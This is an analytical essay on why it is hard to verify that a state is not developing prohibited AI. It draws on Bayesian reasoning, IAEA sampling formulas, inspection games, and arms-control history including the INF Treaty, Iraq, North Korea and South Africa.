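# Verifying that a state is not developing prohibited AI: why absence is harder to prove than presence

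## What has to be shown absent, and to whom

Verification is how states that have signed an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Some checks confirm that something exists, such as a missile in the silo its owner named or the amount of uranium a state reported in a store. Others confirm that something does not exist, such as a secret reactor or a hidden stock of nerve agent. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would rely heavily on checks for absence, because it would mostly require states to refrain from doing things.

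Showing that a state lacks an AI system is much harder than showing that it has one. Suppose a government wants to convince a rival that it has a system able to break into well-defended computer networks. It can run the system against a test network while the rival's experts watch. If it wants to prove that it has no such system, it has nothing to run. Showing the experts a weaker system doesn't rule out a stronger one, and a laboratory tour shows them only what people do in that laboratory on the day of the visit. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws the same contrast and adds a parallel with nuclear weapons, where the established way to prove that you have one is to detonate it, but no single event proves that you have none.

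### Provers and verifiers

The prover is the state whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks it. In an agreement between rivals, each state usually has both roles. A verifier cannot safely assume that the prover is acting in good faith. Harack and colleagues design for a state that tries to demonstrate its compliance while also looking for ways round the checks. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary, meaning one that cheats wherever it expects to get away with it.

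A negative claim is a claim that something does not exist or is not happening, such as "this state has no undeclared training run". The prover normally starts with a declaration, which is a formal list of the items, sites or activities it says it has. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs on it. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed places, but completeness is a negative claim, that nothing anywhere else should have been listed.

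The burden of proof covers both the duty to produce evidence and the rule on who loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. Evidence on negative claims is often inconclusive, so that rule can decide the case.

Monitoring means gathering information, from satellite pictures, sensors or inspectors' visits. Verification adds a judgement about whether that information is consistent with compliance. Enforcement is what the other parties do if it isn't, from protesting to imposing sanctions to leaving the agreement. Usage varies, and Harack and colleagues use "verification" to include monitoring and reporting, but not enforcement. They give it three purposes: to detect violations, to deter them by making detection likely, and to let a compliant state show openly that it is complying. The third is especially hard to achieve when a state has to show that something is absent, because an innocent state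 may have no convincing way to show its innocence.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, illustrates why states should care about verification. Two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each is tempted to cheat. Cooperation can last over repeated rounds if each player can notice cheating and punish it later. If nobody can detect a breach, nobody can credibly threaten to punish it, and a state that would accept limits on itself in return for limits on its rival has little reason to sign an agreement.

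A state often has plenty of evidence about its own conduct but does not want to give it to a rival. Inspectors who visit a military base to look at nuclear weapons, for example, may also learn about the base's weak points. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and its severity depends on how sensitive the information is and how much of it is unrelated to the agreement. A check that revealed only compliance might involve no tradeoff. For AI, the tradeoff is severe by default. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that states fear others will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems, and that companies fear losing the insights behind their commercial lead. A refusal to open a building is therefore weak evidence of guilt, because a state with legal secrets would refuse too.

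### What an AI agreement would limit

Developers build AI models from data (the text or other material a model learns from), algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (computing power). People measure compute in operations performed or in chips. A common unit for chips is the H100 equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia.

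Training is building or improving a model, and inference is running a finished one. A workload is the job that a set of chips is doing at a given time. Training and inference can run on the same chips in the same data centre, so a verifier can know that a data centre is busy without knowing whether anyone there is breaking a rule. Harack and colleagues note that outsiders find it very difficult to classify workloads reliably, even when they have good data on how the hardware is running and the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

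Most verification proposals concentrate on compute because a chip is a manufactured object that sits in one place. Anyone with access to a dataset or an algorithm can copy it, and showing afterwards that nobody did is extremely difficult. Chips made for AI also outperform other hardware by a wide margin, and their supply chain runs through several countries, which makes it hard for one state to build up a large stock unnoticed. In 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that each of the largest models takes tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. They also note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement has to cover them, severely limit their AI performance or accept the gap they leave.

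### The negative claims

One detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving people the use of current, safe applications. The agreement would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. A state bound by rules of that sort would be making at least four negative claims:

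- It is training no model with more compute than the limit allows.
- It has no data centre that it left off its declaration.
- Nobody is doing forbidden work in the data centres that it did declare.
- Nobody is doing banned research, in a data centre or anywhere else.

These call for different evidence. An undeclared data centre is a building full of scarce hardware that draws electricity, so the verifier has to search for it. In a declared data centre, the verifier knows where to look and has to find out what the chips are doing. Research may leave little trace beyond a few people with notebooks and modest computing. Harack and colleagues observe that a state may be able to give a highly credible account of one team's work and still find it very hard to show that no other team exists.

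The compute limit is hard to verify because it applies to a whole training run, which may not take place in one building. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. A developer could then split one forbidden run into a thousand small workloads, each within the limit on its own. To establish that no run exceeded the limit, a verifier would need to tell whether jobs in different places, at different times, belonged to the same model.

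The claims that a verifier can check also differ from the claims that people care about. Harack's examples of what states might want shown are that a rival is not turning civilian AI resources to military use and that it is not building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Neither claim is about the amount of compute used, so a compute limit is only a proxy for them. It becomes a worse proxy as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations then yields a more capable model. A state could keep to the limit for years and still reach the capability it was meant to prevent. Negotiators would have to lower the limit over time or accept that compliance proves less each year.

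Some promises cannot be verified at all. Harack and colleagues leave out agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions, because nothing observable would count as a breach. A pledge such as "We do not seek superintelligence" may be worth having as a norm, but inspectors cannot check it.

### The asymmetry, and three ways of coping with it

Harack and colleagues argue that showing a verifier known or declared objects, facilities, processes and people may be laborious, but a prover can tell what would count as doing so. This is much harder to specify for undeclared things that might exist. They give an example from law, in which a government can publish a statute and point to the people it has prosecuted under it, but would still have great difficulty showing that it was not taking hidden actions that undercut the statute.

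Absence is harder to prove when the prohibited thing is easier to hide. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century had no cooperative verification because governments thought it infeasible to conceal a naval build-up. Any attaché with a view of the shipyards could check that no battleship was being built. With AI, states can use national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence) to roughly track a rival's investment in data centres and power supply, but they cannot reliably learn what every chip in those data centres is computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that such unilateral methods are not enough to verify rules on AI development.

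They name three practices that verifiers use to deal with the asymmetry. One is to base the process on the state's declarations. Inspectors can then test a finite list of concrete statements instead of having to search everywhere for anything prohibited. If the state lies, they also have specific claims that they can show to be false.

Verifiers also look for omissions and inconsistencies in what the state declared. They do this partly to find hidden activity and partly to discourage it, since a state that knows others are looking has to spend money and effort on concealment and may decide the project is not worth it.

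The remaining practice relies on some inputs being finite. If a state's total compute is known, the verifier can rule out forbidden work on every chip it can show is doing permitted work. Suppose a state owns a million H100 equivalents and the verifier has accounted for 950,000 of them. The verifier still cannot rule out a secret project, but can say that any such project has at most 50,000 to work with. A verifier may be able to establish a limit of this kind, even though nobody can establish absence.

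The calculation is only as accurate as its figure of one million. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make the account misleading. They answer that money and skilled people are also limited, so a country that uses large amounts of both in known chip factories has less left for hidden ones. This seems right, but it gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty rather than a count.

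### Treaties that faced the same problem

Arms control has dealt with negative claims for more than sixty years, and a handful of treaties supply most of the experience:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks through inspections and accounts, known as safeguards, that the others are not diverting nuclear material.
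- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans biological weapons and has no formal verification system.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) bans chemical weapons and has an inspectorate of its own.
- The test-ban treaties restrict nuclear explosions, from the partial ban of 1963 to the comprehensive one of 1996, which has not entered into force.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles.
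- The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), beginning in 1991, capped long-range nuclear weapons on both sides.

The record of past arms control is not especially encouraging for AI. States took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they would not sign until they had solved verification. Harack and colleagues explain that states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because the great powers doubted that covert violations would seriously threaten them. Few governments are likely to be as unconcerned about a rival's secret AI programme. Harack and colleagues also describe, without fully endorsing, a pessimistic reading in which no agreement has ever significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute.

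### Where AI agreements stand in late 2026

No international agreement limiting AI development is in force. The United States and China have a channel for talks, but it does not restrict what either country may build. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the channel to the summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. By November the plan for the dialogue included sharing methods of testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

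At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had nonetheless agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation by AI without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is a negative claim, and one that is hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They rate rules on computations in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after the same five years. More than a week after the summit,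 neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The newsletter amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, links that request to verification technology, which could let both countries slow down without relying on each other's word. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers on how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims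 that somebody can check. The researchers describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need further research and testing.

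## Why one sighting settles the matter and a thousand empty searches may not

If inspectors find a single undeclared data centre, they have proved that the state has one, even if they find nothing elsewhere. To prove that the state has none, they would have to rule out every place where one could be. If they search 999 of 1,000 possible sites and find nothing, there could still be one at the last site.

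Logicians call a claim that something exists "existential" and a claim about every member of a group "universal". "There is none" is a universal claim because it means that every place is empty, so proving it by looking requires looking everywhere. Harack and colleagues suggest that verifiers can borrow methods logicians use to prove that something is impossible, such as exhaustion, which means checking every case. That is feasible for 1,000 sites on a list, but not for the whole territory of a large country, because nobody can list every place to check.

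The coelacanth, a large deep-water fish, shows how one sighting can overturn a conclusion drawn from a long search. Palaeontologists had found no coelacanth fossils less than about 66 million years old, so they concluded that the fish was extinct. In 1938 a fishing crew caught a live one off South Africa.

### Can anyone prove a negative?

People often summarise the difficulty as "you can't prove a negative". In *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, Standage (2011), a journalist at The Economist, complains about how often people demand proof that a technology does no harm. He considers this impossible in the same way as proving that there are no black swans.

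In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales calls the saying that you can't prove a negative flatly wrong. He lists weapons of mass destruction in Iraq among the things that people suppose nobody can show to be absent. One of his counterexamples is the law of non-contradiction (no proposition is both true and false), a negative that logicians can derive. Hales adds that anyone can turn a provable claim into a negative by putting two nots in front of it. For example, if you can prove that you exist, you can prove that you are not nonexistent.

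The difficulty of proving a claim depends on how much the claim covers and whether anyone can get to all of it, not on whether it contains the word "not". Inspectors can settle "There is no missile in this silo" by opening the lid. "This declaration is complete" is among the hardest claims in arms control to prove, even though it is worded as a positive statement.

Hales also argues that if unicorns had existed, there would be evidence of them in the fossil record, and since there is none, they never existed. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A verifier might similarly reason that a secret data centre would have shown up on satellite images, and that since none has, the state does not have one.

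The argument then depends on its first premise. That premise is plausible for unicorns, since horse-sized land animals leave bones that people find. The same argument about the coelacanth had a false first premise and reached a false conclusion. Hales admits that he asserts his premises without proving them, and replies that nobody could prove anything if every premise needed its own proof. That is a fair answer in philosophy, but a government whose security depends on the conclusion will still want to know how likely it is that the satellites would have seen the building.

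Hales's last argument is that reasoning from observation never gives certainty about anything, positive or negative. If people scoured the world for Bigfoot, the ape-like creature of North American legend, and found nothing, a believer could still say it was hiding in the next stand of trees. Other conclusions from observation are uncertain too, and Hales gives the example of "all swans are white", which looked safe until Europeans reached Australia and found black ones.

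Hales is right about certainty, but his swan example doesn't show that positive and negative claims are equally hard to prove. "All swans are white" means the same as "there is no swan of another colour", so it is a claim of absence despite its positive wording. Proving that a black swan exists took only one bird. Hales shows that people can establish absence in the everyday sense of making it very probable, but not that this is as easy as establishing presence.

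In *Verification*, a book on arms control for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Krass (1985) describes "professional fear-mongers" who dream up evasion schemes that would defeat the most sophisticated monitoring. Nobody can refute them by pointing to past searches, because if such a scheme had worked, those searches would have found nothing. It is more useful to ask how likely a state is to try the scheme and get away with it.

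### What an empty search is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows that an empty search is usually evidence of absence. The saying Standage also repeats, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is therefore usually false. The strength of the evidence depends on the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found a violation if there was one.

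Write P for the probability of a violation before the search and D for the detection probability. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a violation after an empty search is:

P(1 − D) / [P(1 − D) + (1 − P)]

If 100 out of 1,000 states are cheating, for example, P is 10%. A search with a detection probability of 80% catches 80 of the cheats and misses 20. It also finds nothing in the 900 honest states, so 20 of the 920 states with a clean result are cheating, or 2.2%. If the detection probability is only 30%, 70 of the 970 states with a clean result are cheating, so a clean result lowers the probability that a state is cheating only from 10% to 7.2%.

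A second search helps if it is independent of the first, meaning that cheats who escaped the first are no more likely than others to escape the second. If it also detects 80% of cheats, it then catches 16 of the remaining 20, leaving four among 904 states, or 0.4%.

But suppose the first search used satellite photographs and missed those 20 states because they had built underground. More photographs will miss the same 20, so the probability will stay at 2.2% even after a thousand sets. This supports Standage's advice that anyone who has looked for harm and found none should look again in a different way. Inspectors on the ground or records of electricity use may reveal underground facilities that the photographs miss.

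Many weak searches can also provide less assurance than their number suggests, even when they are independent. If a thousand searches each have a one in a thousand chance of finding an existing violation, and all find nothing, the probability of a violation falls from 10% to 3.9%. A single search with an 80% chance of finding it would lower the probability further if it found nothing.

If a find would raise the probability of a violation, an empty search has to lower it. This is because a verifier's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates it would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example, there is an 8% chance of a find, which would make the violation certain, and a 92% chance of an empty search, which would leave a 2.2% probability of a violation. The average is 10%, which is the current estimate. A poor search may lower the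 probability by too little to matter, so the saying about absence of evidence is reasonable advice about poor searches, but it is wrong in general.

Two countries can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same inspection and still reach different conclusions, because the rule doesn't supply the starting probability of a violation. A neutral country might start at 10% and a rival at 50%. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting a violation finds nothing, the neutral country's estimate falls to 2.2% and the rival's to 17%, so only the neutral country is likely to be reassured.

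A sighting settles the matter only if it could not have an innocent explanation. Suppose the 80% search also raises an alarm in 5% of honest states. Among the 1,000 states, it flags 80 cheats and 45 honest ones, so a flagged state has only a 64% chance of being a cheat. With a false alarm rate of 1%, that chance rises to 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary (2001) gives 1% as an example of the very small rate the agency chooses, since a false alarm there could mean telling the world that nuclear material is missing when it isn't.

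A verifier can often resolve an alarm by inspecting the site. If a satellite shows an unexplained warm roof, inspectors can visit the building and see whether the heat comes from racks of chips or from something harmless, such as a bakery's ovens. After a search that finds nothing, they have no particular site to inspect.

### How many places to check

When the places are on a list, a verifier can calculate how many of them to check. Nuclear inspectors do this routinely, because a store may hold thousands of containers and measuring each one takes time. The IAEA's glossary gives the basic formula:

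n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of violations among them, and b is the chance the verifier is willing to accept of missing every violation. The result, n, is the number of randomly chosen items to check.

If inspectors check n items out of N, each violation has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. If each is left out independently of the others, the chance that all d are left out is (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

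The checks are only approximately independent, because inspectors don't check the same item twice. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr worked out the exact calculation for the IAEA and found that it requires at most three fewer checks than the approximation in the cases that matter for safeguards.

For a list of 1,000 items, the formula gives these results:

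| Violations on the list | Checks needed for a 5% chance of missing them all | Checks needed for a 50% chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 500 |
| 2 | 777 | 293 |
| 10 | 259 | 67 |
| 100 | 30 | 7 |

Inspectors need to find only one violation to know that the state is cheating, so widespread cheating is easy to catch. If 100 of 1,000 items are violations, checking 30 at random is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there is only one violation, inspectors have to check 950 items to have the same chance of finding it.

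The IAEA reduces this problem by asking how much material a state would have to take. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each holding 5.2 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. For this kind of fuel, the IAEA treats 75 kg of uranium-235 as roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, so a state would have to remove 15 assemblies. To have a 50% chance of detecting this, inspectors count all 100 assemblies to see whether any are missing, then test five at random to see whether they are dummies. If one assembly were enough for a bomb, inspectors would have to test 50 to have the same chance.

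Geist gives 50% as the target for material that a state would have to process further before using it in a weapon. The target for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are much closer to weapon use, is 90%.

A state can also make each violation smaller. In plants that handle loose material, it can take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few. Inspectors are then more likely to test a container that is short, but each shortfall is harder to notice. Inspectors respond by mixing methods. For 200 items of about 5 kg each, Geist's example combines six quick tests for missing material, three measurements that are more careful, and one laboratory analysis that can detect a shortfall of around 1%. A state that splits a forbidden training run into many small workloads is using the same tactic.

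The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they test one. If a test detects a violation only half the time, the number of checks needed when there are ten violations rises from 259 to about 518. If there is only one violation, testing every item on the list once still leaves a 50% chance of missing it. This matters for AI because a verifier who picks computing jobs at random still has to tell a forbidden job from a permitted one.

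The formula also applies only to declared sites. If a state declares 1,000 data centres and inspectors test them all with perfect instruments, they still learn nothing directly about any it did not declare.

### A hider who knows about the search

Real violators choose a location with the search in mind, rather than at random as assumed so far. A satellite system might find 80% of all large data centres but only 30% of those that a government has deliberately disguised. Bayes' rule should be applied with the lower figure, so an empty search leaves a 7.2% probability of a violation rather than 2.2%. A verifier that tests its system on buildings nobody was trying to hide will be overconfident.

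A violator can exploit timing in the same way. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models a plant that has a thorough inspection at the end of each year and a lighter one at some point before it. A violator who can see the lighter inspection take place only has to consider starting at the beginning of the year or right after the inspectors leave, because those times give the longest gap before the next inspection.

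An inspection game is a mathematical model of the contest between an inspector with limited resources and a party who may want to break the rules. The American arms control agency commissioned early studies of such games in the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the inspected party to obey the rules.

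The main remedy is to select inspection sites at random. Suppose inspectors can visit 100 of 1,000 sites. If the state can predict which 100, it puts its one violation somewhere else and the inspectors have no chance of finding it. If they pick the sites at random just before setting out, they have a 10% chance of visiting the site with the violation, wherever it is. If the state needs ten sites for its project, they have about a 65% chance of visiting at least one of them.

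Advance warning can make random inspections ineffective. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines from ticket inspections on public transport brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost, though in theory they should have covered the cost. Avenhaus attributes the shortfall partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before they could begin. A state that gets a day's notice of a visit can likewise avoid being caught if it can stop or disguise the forbidden work within a day.

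Spreading a fixed number of visits over time is hard because a violator can count how many have been made. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises a model of this problem by the mathematician Melvin Dresher. The smallest case has one visit available over two months. We assume that a visit always catches a violation in progress, and that the state would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by getting away with it.

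If the inspector always comes in the same month, the state cheats in the other. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector comes in January with a probability of one third and otherwise in February. January is less likely because once the state has seen the inspector, it can cheat in February at no risk. With these odds, the state can expect to gain a third of what it would gain with no inspections, whether it cheats in January or waits to see if the inspector comes.

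A fixed quota of inspections is therefore a weakness in itself. If the inspector tossed a coin each month to decide whether to visit, the two months would still average one visit, but the state would face a 50% chance of detection in each and its expected gain would be zero. An agreement that sets a number of inspections a year and lets the state keep count loses some of the deterrent effect of random inspection.

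Inspectors need to keep the dates of their visits secret, but they do better if they announce the probabilities they use to choose them. In von Stengel's model, a state that knows the inspector has committed to the random schedule obeys the rules for as long as any visits remain. Avenhaus reaches a similar result when inspections can produce false alarms. An inspector who felt sure that the state was complying would prefer not to inspect, since any alarm would be false and embarrassing. A state that understood this would cheat. If the inspector credibly commits to inspecting anyway, with a suitable rate of false alarms, the state's best response is to comply, provided that the chance of escaping detection is small enough given what the state would gain by cheating and the punishment it would face if caught.

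Inspections can be random without being spread evenly. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should put more effort where cheating would benefit a violator most, and that violators will concentrate there too. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, apply this idea to uranium enrichment plants. They combine a game with a simulation of how a state might cheat to decide how an inspectorate should spend a limited budget.

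Officials and political scientists have objected that these models treat states as likely cheats even after they have ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what would happen if it cheated, which seems to answer the objection. A more serious limit is that the models assume the possible violations are already known. Random inspections can deal with a state that chooses its place and time cleverly, but not with one that has found a method the inspectors never thought of.

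### What makes absence provable

The quantities in these calculations correspond to four features of a prohibited activity: a bounded domain, a visible signature, a large minimum size and a long duration. When an activity has all four, an empty search can come close to proof of its absence.

A bounded domain is a known, finite set of places where the activity could be. The sampling formula only works in a bounded domain, because it needs a value for N. Sometimes the boundary already exists, as it did when battleships had to be built in shipyards. A treaty can also create one. If the rules require every advanced AI chip to be in a registered building, a cluster of chips anywhere else is a violation, whatever it is computing. Inspectors still have to search for such clusters, but they don't have to work out what the chips were doing.

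A violation's signature determines how likely inspectors are to recognise it when they are looking at it. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground a great distance away. A large data centre draws a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, but this signature is the same whether or not the data centre is legal. A forbidden job on a permitted chip has a much fainter signature, and an operator can disguise the job to make it fainter still.

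A prohibited project is easier to detect if it has to be large, because large projects are easier to spot and sampling is more likely to catch one that needs many items. Physics keeps the minimum size fairly stable for uranium, but algorithmic progress can lower it for AI. Suppose a forbidden training run needs ten of the 1,000 data centres on a list. Inspectors would then need to check 259 data centres for 95% confidence. If better algorithms later let a developer do the same work in one data centre, inspectors would need to check 950 for the same confidence.

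The longer an activity lasts, the more chances the verifier has to detect it. If each month brings an independent 20% chance of detection, a project that takes one month has an 80% chance of escaping detection, one that takes three months has a 51% chance, and one that takes a year has a 7% chance. The IAEA also plans around duration. Geist explains that it normally aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material within the time a state would need to turn that material into a weapon. The equivalent for AI would be to detect a forbidden training run before it finishes, because once it ends the developer can copy the model elsewhere and return the chips to permitted work.

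A secret data centre lacks a bounded search area, but it has a signature, a large minimum size and, usually, a long life. A small group doing banned research may have none of these four features. A verifier could search for such a group for years and barely change its estimate of the probability that one exists.

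## Declarations, and how inspectors test whether they are complete

A declaration gives inspectors a finite list of things to check, which they don't have when searching a whole country. If a state declares 40 missile bases and the number of missiles at each, inspectors have 40 places to visit and a number to check at each.

The list also makes it a violation to leave a site off. Treaties that require states to declare certain sites usually forbid the same activity anywhere else. Scher and colleagues, whose draft AI treaty copies this rule, note that it already applies under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where states have declared 97 production facilities. An inspector who finds an unlisted nerve agent plant therefore doesn't have to establish what its owner meant to do with it.

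Any later measurement, document or defector may contradict a false declaration. The risk is smaller for honest governments, but they still face it because large organisations lose track of things and a first list will probably contain mistakes. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the declaration system that negotiators built in the 1980s. Each missile or bomber stayed on the list until its owner destroyed or converted it. The two superpowers exchanged updated lists at regular intervals, and inspectors arrived at short notice to check whether a selection of the entries was correct. Mayhew and colleagues observe that arms control has mostly concerned declared weapons, while nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons,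 also depends on whether the list is complete.

### Why zero is easier to check than a ceiling

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles, launchers and bases in a memorandum, and the other side's inspectors could visit the listed bases. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

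Suppose the treaty had instead allowed each side to keep 100 missiles. A satellite photograph of one on a forest road wouldn't prove a breach, because it could be one of the permitted 100. Unless every permitted missile carried a tag, inspectors would have to find 101 different missiles and be sure they hadn't counted one twice after its crew moved it. Under a total ban, finding a single missile after the deadline for destroying them is enough to prove a breach.

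Permitted missiles also provide cover for forbidden ones. A state that may keep 100 missiles needs a factory, trained crews, spare parts and test flights, all of which can also serve a hidden 101st. After a total ban, none of these has a lawful purpose, and the INF Treaty made a test flight itself a breach. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that national security restrictions on inspectors will also be less severe when a type of weapon is eliminated rather than limited. A state presumably worries less about what inspectors might learn about a weapon it no longer relies on.

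When a treaty bans a missile outright, a single sighting proves a violation, but hidden missiles are no easier to find. In 1990 East Germany chose to disclose that its army had SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned and the Soviet declaration had not listed there. No inspector had found them. Moscow replied that it had handed them over before signing the treaty.

Inspectors must also be able to recognise the banned item. The Soviet Union could still build a longer-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore watched the gates of the factory at Votkinsk around the clock. Scher and colleagues recount that, under the treaty, inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and, in some cases, x-ray it.

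The inspections ran for 13 years and ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres, Russia eventually acknowledged the missile but said its range was shorter. The treaty no longer provided for inspections that could check this, and its commission for such disputes could not resolve the disagreement. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

### Iraq's correct and incomplete declaration

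Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons has to place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which commits it to a complete declaration. In practice, according to Mayhew and colleagues, the agency concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. Inspectors counted fuel, measured samples of it, sealed containers and left cameras running, then compared the results with the state's reports.

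Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. One of its methods separated uranium with giant electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and few analysts expected anyone to revive.

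Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit, so more frequent visits to the same rooms would not have uncovered it. The inspectors' reports on the declared fuel had been accurate, but anyone who took them to mean that Iraq had no weapons programme was wrong.

In February 1992 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed that, without a new treaty, the agency could demand a special inspection at a site that a state had not declared. But the agency lacked routine access to such sites and the information to decide which ones to request access to.

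### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea was the first hard test of the new approach. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't deliver its first declaration until May 1992. It reported that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms a bomb needs.

The inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, including wipes from equipment and samples of waste, and sent them to laboratories abroad. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, so the decay works as a clock that starts again at each separation. After t years, the share of the original plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is:

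1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

Inspectors can estimate when plutonium was separated from spent fuel by measuring how much of its plutonium-241 has since decayed into americium-241. About 4.7% decays after one year and 13.5% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. The IAEA concluded from the samples that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

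The waste samples were also inconsistent with North Korea's declaration. Plutonium and the waste from making it come from the same fuel, so both should contain the same mixture of plutonium isotopes (forms of the element with different weights). In the North Korean samples the two mixtures differed, so there had to be both plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared.

American satellite photographs then showed two sites near Yongbyon that appeared to hold undeclared waste. North Korea said the sites were military and refused to let inspectors examine them properly. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

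A cross-check can show that a declaration is incomplete without showing what is missing. The inspectors had shown within months that this declaration was false, whereas years of visits to Tuwaitha had never shown that Iraq's was. But they could not say how much plutonium was missing. It might have been grams or enough for a bomb, and without access to the waste they had no good way to narrow the range.

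### South Africa opens its records

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn, including highly enriched uranium, but didn't mention what the uranium had been for. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and had taken them apart before joining the treaty.

Inspectors had to establish that South Africa had declared all its bomb material and that no seventh bomb existed. The government offered them access to any place at any time. They interviewed people who had worked on the programme and studied years of operating records from the enrichment plant to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. Their early calculations did not match the declared stock. After further work on the records, the IAEA concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what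 the plant could have produced and found no sign that anything was missing.

This is the closest any case has come to proving a declaration complete, but the conclusion was only that nothing pointed to an omission. The government had destroyed most of the bombs' design documents before the announcement, so the inspectors could not check everything against written records.

Mayhew and colleagues rightly conclude that judging whether a declaration is complete depends on access to information and locations. But South Africa could give such access because it had abandoned its whole programme and wanted other countries to believe it. A state that intends to keep a lawful military programme alongside the forbidden one would find it much harder to offer the same access.

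### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can accept on top of its existing safeguards agreement. It makes the declaration much longer by requiring the state to report uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site. The last requirement would have covered the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

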